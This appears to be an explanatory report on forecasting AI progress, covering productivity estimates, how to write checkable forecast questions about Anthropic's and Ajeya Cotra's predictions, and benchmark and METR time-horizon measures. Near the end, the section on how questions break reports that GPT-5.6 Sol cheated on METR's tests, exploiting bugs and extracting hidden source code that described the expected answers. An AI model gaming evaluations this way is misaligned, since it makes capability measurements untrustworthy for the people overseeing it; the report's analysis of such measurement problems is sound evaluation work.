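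| Share of GDP affected | Average saving | Total gain | Points a year over 10 years | Points a year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 0.65% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 13% | 3.25% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 0.73 | 0.36 |

The first row is close to Acemoglu's upper estimate, and the last is close to the usual reading of Goldman's 7 percent. Compared with the first row, the last assumes that AI affects five times as much of the economy and saves a little over twice as much on each task. Neither assumption is far-fetched, which is why serious economists can reach such different estimates.

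The share of tasks exposed is a poor guide to which estimate will be larger. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and finds that 42 percent of US jobs qualify. Using a similar 50 percent threshold, Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs put the share at only 7 percent of US employment. Yet Goldman's estimate for productivity growth is about ten times Penn Wharton's, so the gap must come from the other assumptions. Acemoglu counts only a small part of what others count because he thinks that most exposed tasks have little value, or that AI can't yet do them reliably.

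The speed of adoption changes the yearly rate even when the total gain is the same, as the last two columns show. Exposure doesn't determine how quickly people adopt AI either. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* suggests that knowing why some workers adopt AI and others don't may matter as much as knowing what it can do.

The formula leaves out new products and faster research, which are the hardest effects to estimate. The critical essay calls this omission the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper, and argues that even a mild change, such as research that relies more on computing, could double productivity growth. Cheaper tasks raise growth only until firms finish adopting AI. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year in total factor productivity, also argued that the gains are likely to be temporary unless AI automates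 the production of ideas as well.

Even if AI halved the cost of every task in the economy, total factor productivity would double only once, which over ten years is 7.2 percentage points a year. That is well short of the 16 points in Amodei's scenario. Growth that fast would require AI to keep producing new ideas through research, or to replace workers so completely that the economy can grow as fast as it can build machines. Anton Korinek has modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity grows more than 18 percent a year. The main counterargument is that industries AI barely improves will take up a growing share of spending and hold back average growth.

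### From assisted hours to output

Multiplying LEAP's forecast of assisted work hours by an assumed productivity gain gives an estimate of the effect on output. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours by the end of 2030. If people produce 25 percent more in each assisted hour, output rises by 0.18 × 0.25, or 4.5 percent, compared with an economy without generative AI. Under that assumption, 4.5 percent is an upper limit, because people may spend some of the time they save on longer breaks or on work that nobody needs.

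The 25 percent figure may be too low. Workers are 33 percent more productive in each hour they use generative AI, according to a paper quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025). The researchers asked users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts the time saved at 1.41 percent of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.17 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Workers used AI in 4.1 and 6.3 percent of work hours in those periods, and dividing the time saved by these shares gives a gain of about 34 percent both times.

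That gain is uncertain because the survey asks only which days people used AI and roughly how long they used it, with answers such as 15 to 59 minutes a day. The researchers can therefore only place the share of hours assisted by AI between 1.6 and 6.6 percent in late 2024, and the 4.1 percent is the midpoint. The same time savings imply a gain of 88 percent per assisted hour at the lower bound and 21 percent at the upper bound. LEAP will settle its question with the midpoint, so the gain to pair with its forecast is 34 percent.

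A quarter of the experts forecast 9 percent of hours or less, and a quarter forecast 30 percent or more. The possible gains in output therefore vary widely:

| Hours assisted in 2030 | 10% gain per hour | 25% gain per hour | 34% gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 18% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| 30% | 3.0% | 7.5% | 10.2% |

Some of this gain has already happened. If AI assisted 6.3 percent of work hours in mid-2026 and each of those hours produced 25 percent more, output was already up by 1.6 percent. Reaching 18 percent of hours would add another 2.9 percentage points by the end of 2030, or about 0.6 points a year. That annual gain is within the OECD's range and four times the Penn Wharton figure.

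The baseline also needs checking. LEAP told its panelists that AI assisted with 2 percent of work hours in September 2024. LEAP's question described this as the average of a range from 1.3 to 5.4 percent, but the average of those two numbers is 3.35. Krohn (2025), in *Odds of AGI by 2040*, repeats a figure of about 2 percent. The 2 percent came from an earlier version of the study. Murphy and colleagues later used the revised figure of 4.1 percent and reported a more than fourfold increase.

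| Baseline | Increase needed to reach 18% |
|---|---|
| 2.0%, shown to the panel | 9 times |
| 4.1%, revised figure for late 2024 | 4.4 times |
| 6.3%, second quarter of 2026 | 2.9 times |

The panel had seen a baseline of 2 percent, so the median expert's forecast of 18 percent was a ninefold increase, not a fourfold one. Nobody knows what the experts would have answered if they had seen the revised baseline of 4.1 percent. An expert who expected a ninefold increase would have answered 37 percent. The wrong baseline probably also distorted the panel's short-term forecast. The median for the end of 2025 was 4 percent, about what the revised data already showed for the year before.

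Use since then fits the 2030 forecast fairly well. The share of hours assisted will reach 12 or 13 percent by the end of 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or 19 to 24 percent if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

The survey is harder to reconcile with the low estimates. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) estimated from the time workers saved that productivity had risen 1.1 percent across the workforce. They had measured savings of 1.4 percent of hours, so about four-fifths of the time saved became output. At that ratio, the savings in mid-2026 imply a productivity gain of about 1.7 percent, which is already more than Penn Wharton projected for 2035 and more than Acemoglu's range for GDP. Either the low estimates were too low or workers overstate how much time AI saves them. Some overstatement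 is plausible, because workers have to guess how long a job would have taken without AI.

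## Writing questions that can be checked

Two forecasters who agree on a definition, a date and a unit can still disagree later about who was right if neither wrote down what evidence would settle the question. Daniel Kokotajlo said in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that people often talk past each other when they use abstractions such as "fast versus slow takeoff", and that he would rather each person told a concrete story about the future. A checkable question is a very short version of such a story, describing one observation that somebody could make by a set date.

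### From a claim to a question

To turn the claim "AI companies will earn far more in 2026" into a question, the writer first lists what the speaker might plausibly have meant. "Earn" could refer to sales or profit, and "in 2026" could refer to the whole year or to the annual rate reached by its end. If sales grow fivefold over the year at a steady rate, the year-end figure (December's sales times twelve) is nearly twice the total for the year.

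Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, once mixed up these two readings. In December 2024 she answered a survey question from a team called Sage about annualised AI revenue at the end of 2025, meaning December's revenue times twelve. As she recounts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she thought the question was about the year's total, and she forecast about $17 billion. The annualised figure turned out to be $30.5 billion. The year's total did come to about $17 billion, but she concluded that the match was a coincidence, because she had probably just multiplied Sage's starting figure of $4.5 billion by a growth factor. A friend later put the true starting figure at about $6.4 billion. Multiplying that by the same factor gives about $24 billion, which is much closer to the actual annualised figure.

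Having chosen a reading, the writer names the quantity, the threshold, the population (who or what the question covers), the date and the source. Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion. A complete question using that figure could look like this:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Revenue in December 2026, times 12 |
| Threshold | More than $110 billion |
| Population | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined |
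| Date | Sales up to 31 December 2026; answer due by 30 June 2027 |
| Source | Company accounts; for a company that publishes none, Sage's estimate |
| Edge cases | If a company merges with another, count only its AI sales; ignore revisions after the due date |
| If the source fails | A named accountant chooses the best public estimate, or declares the question void |

According to thezvi, Anthropic had sales of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year. Cotra had given a 20 percent chance that all three companies together would end the year below $60 billion, which now looks very unlikely.

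Question writers can find edge cases by inventing a result and asking two people to settle the question separately. Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI would play Pokémon, or some other game about as hard, as well as an ordinary ten-year-old does. She later reported on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that Fable, another Anthropic model, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. The May result is enough if "as well" means finishing the game, but only the June result counts if it means finishing in roughly the time a child would take. Cost is another common edge case, since an AI might manage a task only with an unreasonable amount of computing. Cotra's default is to let the AI spend about what a person would charge for the same work.

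An organisation may stop publishing the series a question relies on, or change its method. A change of method turned the 2 percent of work hours that LEAP showed its panel into 4.1 percent. Question writers should specify which version counts and who decides the outcome if no version is available.

### What an easy question leaves out

Some questions are very easy to settle. The research group Epoch AI publishes a score that combines 37 benchmarks, and Cotra's median forecast for the best score at the end of 2026 was 169. Anyone can look up the actual score, but few people care about the number itself.

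Cotra's definition of the full automation of AI research is much closer to what people care about. It is met when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 percent, but no company is going to run that experiment. By August she was using a slightly different milestone, the point at which the company would be better off losing all those people than losing its AI agents. This is easier to imagine but no easier to observe.

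Most useful questions fall somewhere between these two, but this compromise creates a predictable bias. Cotra noted that she had picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Questions about such tasks will therefore tend to come true before the broad claim does. Adding a question that is harder to specify, and having a person judge it, partly corrects for this.

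A question can also fail to measure what the forecaster had in mind if it combines two skills. Cotra gave a 20 percent chance that an AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August 2026, AI agents had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write such a paper. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she considered the forecast beaten "in spirit". Separate questions about the proof and the write-up would have avoided the problem.

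### Which questions to ask

A broad claim needs several questions because the answer to any single one can be yes for reasons that have little to do with the claim. An author at Epoch AI tested how close AI was to taking their job by giving it specific tasks from their work, including rebuilding the website for Epoch's economic model of AI. The AI produced a functioning site, but it lacked some features, and many of its predictions differed vastly from the official model's. The answer to "Can AI build a working website?" would therefore be yes, even though the AI couldn't do the author's job.

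The best questions have high diagnostic value, which means that their answers should change a reader's view of the claim by a lot. The calculation uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the indicator if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose an indicator has a 90 percent chance of appearing if the claim is true and 30 percent if it is false. Seeing it triples the odds, because 90 ÷ 30 is 3. If the chances are 90 and 85 percent, seeing it multiplies the odds by only 1.06. Here are the results for a reader who starts at 50 percent:

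| Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the indicator appears | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The indicator in the middle row is almost no evidence when it appears, but its absence is mildly informative. The indicator in the bottom row is a rare and dramatic event, such as an AI making a major discovery without help. Seeing it would nearly settle whether the claim is true, but it usually won't happen even if the claim is true, so it isn't enough on its own.

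People tend to forget the figure for "if it is false". Believers in a claim can usually list many things it predicts, but most of those would happen even if the claim were false. The question writer should get this figure from a sceptic.

Indicators also overlap. If two indicators each triple the odds of a claim, together they multiply the odds by nine if they are independent given whether the claim is true. If they always appear together, the second adds no evidence. Five questions about coding therefore provide much less evidence than one question each about coding, laboratory work, office work, revenue and employment.

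### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic's March 2025 forecast is a good test of the procedure because the company named abilities and a date but didn't name anyone to judge whether the forecast came true. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the forecast checkable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

Greenblatt first had to choose among several wordings. Anthropic's announcement used the words "we expect" and cited Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had written only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic was cautious about 2027 but also wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". Someone could be confident of that and still give early 2027 only a 25 percent chance. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic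 meant about 50 percent.

The deadline was unclear too. Greenblatt would normally read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year, but he allowed six and set the cut-off at 1 July 2027. The submission has "late 2026 or 2027", which runs to the end of December 2027. A fair record would score the forecast against both dates.

The table turns each of the four abilities Anthropic listed into a question with a deadline of 1 July 2027. The thresholds are suggestions, and Anthropic might reject some of them. The last row is Greenblatt's own test, which he inferred from Amodei's description.

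| Ability | Question | Source | Known by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches Nobel laureates in most disciplines | Does one system's unaided research equal a top prize-winner's in at least three of biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering? | Nine leading researchers in each field, by majority | Striking results in mathematics; no general verdict |
| Uses every interface a digital worker has | Does it complete 90 of 100 office tasks that need text, audio, video, a mouse and a browser? | An independent tester | Long video games finished; whole errands unproven |
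| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Does it finish at least half of 20 two-week projects, with people only answering its questions? | The same tester | Described by Anthropic as part of a future system |
| Controls laboratory and factory equipment | Has it planned and run an experiment in three outside laboratories, with no one correcting its instructions? | The laboratories' reports | Described by Anthropic as part of a future system |
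| Automates AI research | Can it advance AI without human help at least as fast as people now do? | Company staff and outside evaluators | No |

The first row is harder to judge in mathematics, computer science and engineering, which have no Nobel Prize. The judges would have to use the Fields Medal, the Turing Award or something similar.

Anthropic described one kind of system with all the abilities, so four yes answers about four different systems wouldn't be enough. A yes on two-week projects or AI research would also be much better evidence than a yes on operating a browser or sending commands to laboratory equipment, which a mediocre AI could do.

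The public evidence is fairly clear that AI does not yet meet Greenblatt's test, which requires "fully or virtually fully" automating AI research. CBS News reported in October 2026 that AI was not yet capable of recursive self-improvement. According to a list that thezvi discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks, which is a large share but far short of full automation.

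Anthropic still treated powerful AI as a future development. Its draft prospectus, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, described systems that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" and run for weeks with little or no human intervention. This definition is harder to meet than the 2025 one, which required systems to match or exceed Nobel laureates in "most" disciplines. A grader should use the 2025 wording for the 2025 forecast.

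In December 2026, nobody can mark the forecast wrong yet, though nothing public suggests that it has come true. Greenblatt gave it a 6 percent chance. He would call it clearly false if, by July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of three things: automate AI research, automate remote scientific work within a typical laboratory or company in most fields, or do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. This rule doesn't define success, so if AI could do only one of the three, someone would have to judge whether the forecast had come true.

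Jack Clark's May 2026 forecast is evidence against the 50 percent reading. In September 2025 he had confirmed that Anthropic still held roughly this view. But on Greenblatt's reading, powerful AI could train its own successor, and Clark gave AI that can do this only a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. To be consistent, he must have given powerful AI no more than a 30 percent chance of arriving by July 2027. He may have raised the 30 percent figure in his October revision.

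### Checkpoints

Readers would also learn little by waiting until July 2027. Suppose one view gives powerful AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by then and another gives it 6 percent. If it doesn't arrive, the odds in favour of the second view rise by a factor of only 1.9 (94 ÷ 50), because events given a well-judged 50 percent chance still fail to happen about half the time. Earlier checkpoints add evidence and give people time to act on it.

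Anthropic had published almost no checkable predictions, so Greenblatt wrote some on its behalf. He kept the order of events in *AI 2027* but shortened the timeline to about 60 percent of its original length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
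| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | All or nearly all AI research |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower, so that December 2026 would look like March in this table. He also wrote in advance that if the June row came true, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6 to about 15 percent. That multiplies his odds by 2.8, so for him the June checkpoint was about as informative as the 90-and-30 indicator.

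Outsiders can't check most of this table, because the speed-ups happen inside companies. The closest public measure is METR's time horizon. Greenblatt extended its trend and got tasks of about 16 hours, at a 50 percent success rate, by the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast in January was 24 hours, but within weeks she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her software forecasts "already feel much too conservative".

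Software skills therefore grew faster than Greenblatt's trend, but they still seem to have fallen short of the timeline he wrote for Anthropic. The company told investors in its amended prospectus that no existing model had crossed its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Greenblatt had also planned for a result between the two forecasts, in which case he would move his own dates earlier and thought Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

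The weakness of these checkpoints is that Anthropic never agreed to them. Greenblatt assumed fairly smooth progress, so someone who expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027 could miss every checkpoint without being wrong. Checkpoints work best when the forecaster writes or at least agrees to them.

### Conditional questions

Amodei (2026) restated the forecast with a condition in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that powerful AI is likely if AI's scaling laws, which link more computing power to greater ability, continue "for only a year or two longer". Counting from the essay's date, that means between June 2027 and June 2028, a range that starts just before Greenblatt's cut-off and ends about a year after it.

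A conditional forecast needs two questions, one for the condition and one for the result. Here the first question would need a measure of ability, the rate at which it must keep rising, and an end date. Otherwise, a defender of the forecast could explain away any failure by saying that the scaling laws had stopped holding.

The record should also mention a slowdown as a condition. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). If companies did slow down, powerful AI might arrive later than he predicted for a reason unrelated to his technical judgement.

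Pairs of conditional questions are easy to misread as estimates of cause and effect. In this invented example, fast and slow technical progress are equally likely, and a slowdown makes powerful AI less likely in both cases:

| Technical progress | Chance of a slowdown | Chance of powerful AI by 2028 with a slowdown | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Slow | 10% | 5% | 10% |
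| Overall | 35% | 44% | 32% |

Companies in the example mostly slow down when progress is already fast, so the bottom row is not evidence that slowing down makes powerful AI more likely.

### Judges and bets

Greenblatt thought that employees of AI companies could easily tell whether AI had automated their own research, while outsiders might have to wait if the best systems stayed inside the companies. But employees also have a stake in the answer. A sensible compromise is to appoint three judges before the outcome is known and let them question employees. No judge should work for a developer or have bet on the result. The judges should give written reasons and be free to answer "can't tell".

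For cases that are hard to test, Cotra planned to rely on friends who understand current AI. In August she also delegated much of the checking to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. They gave different answers about whether an AI had organised a child's birthday party. Fable's answer was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. AI judges can search quickly, but somebody has to look at what they find. Fable's first answer on Cotra's forecast for a short video was that AI had met it, but when she asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

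To bet, both sides must agree on all of this in advance. Greenblatt's 6 percent and Anthropic's supposed 50 percent are far enough apart that both sides could expect to profit from a bet. At odds of 25 percent, the believer stakes $250 against the sceptic's $750. The believer then expects an average profit of $250 (0.5 × 750 − 0.5 × 250), and the sceptic expects $190 (0.94 × 250 − 0.06 × 750).

Ordinary bets work badly for extreme outcomes, because a believer may expect money to be worthless by the time they win. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. At the same odds, ignoring interest, the sceptic would pay $1,000 now and get $1,333 back if powerful AI hadn't arrived by July 2027. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but conceded that such a bet doesn't work for people who are certain of doom or utopia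 soon after AGI. Believers can also borrow from a bank, so the bet has to offer them better terms than a loan. A refusal to bet is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't believe their own forecast.

### Cotra's tasks for 2026

Cotra's forecasts include most of the details missing from Anthropic's. In January 2026 she published five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of being able to do by 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December that year, and five harder ones at about 20 percent. Most of the easier tasks are everyday ones, but one is a mathematics problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students.

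| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status on 13 August | Harder task (20%) | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
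| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel to match | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 IMO problem | Done | Write a publishable paper | Ambiguous |

If the five easier tasks are independent and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The chance of at least four is about 74 percent, which fits Cotra's expectation of getting four right.

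The tasks probably aren't independent, because a fast year for AI would make all of them more likely. Suppose a fast year has a two-thirds chance and a slow year one-third, and each task has a 95 percent chance in a fast year and 50 percent in a slow one. Each task still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance of all five rises to 53 percent. For Anthropic's four abilities, someone who gave each an 80 percent chance and thought them independent should have given powerful AI only a 41 percent chance.

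The two lists together show how far AI has come better than either would alone, provided the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Cotra later thought her two video tasks were too close, because making four coherent minutes may be most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film. She also changed the wording of one task. In January the AI had to match "a top player" at *Slay the Spire 2*, but in August she described the standard as a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is easier to meet. This didn't affect her August score, but a grader should use the January wording.

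Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. She had also given a 5 percent chance that by the end of 2026 an AI would beat the world's leading expert in every field, a target somewhat harder than powerful AI. She didn't think the early results meant she should automatically raise that figure. An AI that passed all five easier tasks could still fail the wedding task, and party planning and olympiad problems are very different from statecraft.

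## Choosing measures of capability

Cotra has to judge each of her ten tasks separately, and her list covers only 2026. A forecast about 2027 or 2028 is easier to track if it refers to a series that somebody publishes regularly. For AI capabilities, the usual choices are a benchmark, an index that combines several benchmarks, or METR's time horizon. All three are proxies for something nobody can measure directly.

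### Benchmarks and indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Forecasting questions about benchmark scores are easy to write, but benchmarks saturate, which means that the best models all score too close to the maximum to tell apart. According to Sarma and colleagues, this often happens to leading benchmarks within two years of release. Test questions also leak into training data, so a correct answer may come from memorization instead of reasoning.

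Scores can rise quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September 2026 with the same kind of test software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

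Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, one on which each extra unit means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Going from 10 to 20 percent on a benchmark may take far more new ability than going from 80 to 90, or far less. Benchmark scores are therefore better for judging which model is ahead, or whether one passes a threshold, than for judging how much better a model is or whether progress has doubled.

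The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cotra used for one of her forecasts, avoids the ceiling of a single benchmark by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. Harder benchmarks can then distinguish models that have all solved the easier ones. A point on the index means little by itself, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb for interpreting it. Among the models METR tested, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success, so a 15-point rise would correspond to about three doublings.

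Combining benchmarks doesn't remove a bias they share. The three measures on which Epoch AI found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields are natural targets for training because software can check the answers. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Time horizons

METR's unit is easier to understand, because it is the time a person would need to complete a task. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

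The curve has this form, where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k)

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder. Naam puts its 80 percent horizon at 4 hours. If the first figure is exactly 16, k is 1 and the model already had a 29 percent chance of completing a 40-hour task, so an AI with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would raise that chance by only 21 percentage points.

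A 16-hour horizon means that an AI is expected to complete half of the METR tasks that take people 16 hours. Agents usually finish them several times faster than people. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the result doesn't apply to every kind of 16-hour job. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

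Statisticians have also questioned the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured while models were in the easier range may be too short for forecasting later progress.

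*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), another reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found the trend more robust than the individual time horizons. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

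Question writers also have to check which time horizon a source means. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes when the model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers' median prediction was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, so progress outpaced their forecast within months.

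### Converting "tasks that take a person weeks"

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that if the trend held, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar milestone, AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own, as a trigger for governments to rethink plans that assume a long timeline. To put a date on either, an analyst needs a starting horizon, a target length and a doubling time:

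months needed = log₂(target ÷ starting horizon) × doubling time in months

Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 40-hour working week takes 1.32 doublings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates are close to four. Counting from March 2026, the horizon would reach 40 hours in August (5 months) at four months per doubling, or in December (9 months) at seven.

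The table repeats the calculation for a 160-hour working month, for both ends of METR's interval for Mythos Preview (8.5 to 55 hours), and for an 80 percent success rate.

| Horizon in March 2026 | Months to 40 hours, doubling every 4 months | Months to 40 hours, every 7 months | Months to 160 hours, every 4 months | Months to 160 hours, every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 5 | 9 | 13 | 23 |
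| 8.5 hours, 50% success | 9 | 16 | 17 | 30 |
| 55 hours, 50% success | Already reached | Already reached | 6 | 11 |
| 4 hours, 80% success | 13 | 23 | 21 | 37 |

Requiring an 80 percent success rate adds two doublings, or 8 to 14 months, which is about as much as lengthening the task from a week to a month.

Anthropic's claim uses the plural "weeks", so 80 hours is a better target for it than 40. AI would complete half of 80-hour tasks by December 2026 at the faster rate, or by July 2027 at the slower one. It would complete 80 percent of them by August 2027 at the faster rate, or by September 2028 at the slower one, so "in 2027" is right for 80 percent success only at the faster rate.

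The claim also doesn't specify which person. METR's testers are skilled but new to the project. Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. A week of that expert's work could therefore be a 400-hour task on METR's scale, and AI would reach 50 percent success on tasks of that length 19 or 33 months after March 2026.

METR couldn't have confirmed any of these dates with the tasks it was using in March. Only five of the 228 were designed to take 16 hours or more, The Decoder reported, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In a chart that Naam describes, Benjamin Todd estimated that the strongest available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But he converted that figure from another proxy, Anthropic's internal capability index, rather than measuring it on completed tasks.

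METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The results cover more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than METR's earlier tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work needed judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of them useful. A forecast of AI that does weeks of research should therefore include questions about both judgement and task length.

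### How questions break

A question's writer can't control what happens to the measure afterwards. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

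| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A question asking whether METR would measure a horizon of 24 hours by July would resolve no under the standard rule and yes under the other two. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative ones, so it isn't a neutral compromise. The standard rule is the best default for a forecast about useful work, because an employer can't use a stolen answer. But METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, so the question should also require an estimate that METR considers robust.

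Test software caused a similar problem for ARC-AGI-3. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between steps. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets every model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9 percent, for about $7,000 less, with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and summarises long histories. Astra still scored 96.7 percent with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none".

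Many outlets compared the 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had done so too. The like-for-like comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8.

OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings customers use, and showed that two of those settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI benefits from that choice, but its argument is reasonable for a forecast about what products can do. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should manage with the minimal setup, which also lets people compare companies fairly. ARC Prize now reports both scores, so anyone writing a forecast question has to specify which one counts.

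Sometimes the test itself changes. Epoch AI corrected its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in June 2026, fixing errors that affected 42 percent of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. If a question had asked when an AI would solve 45 of the hardest problems, no AI could have done so on the new version. METR also changed its task set in January and re-estimated only 14 of 33 models (METR, 2026). Its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours, so the same model would have failed a three-hour threshold before the change and passed it afterwards.

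A benchmark can also lose its backers, as when OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding benchmarks. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in one of them, SWE-bench Verified, and found that at least 59.4 percent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Someone could still settle a question about SWE-bench Verified, but the result would be weaker evidence of coding ability than the question's writer intended.

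These clauses would have prevented most of the trouble:

| Problem | Clause |
|---|---|
| Revised problems | "Use FrontierMath v2, as published on 12 June 2026." |
| Different test software | "Use the Standard harness and the semi-private games, at any reasoning effort." |
| Cheating | "Cheating attempts count as failures, and METR must not have called the estimate unreliable." |
| A test that is too easy or discredited | "If METR replaces its task set, use the replacement, with the threshold adjusted as described below." |
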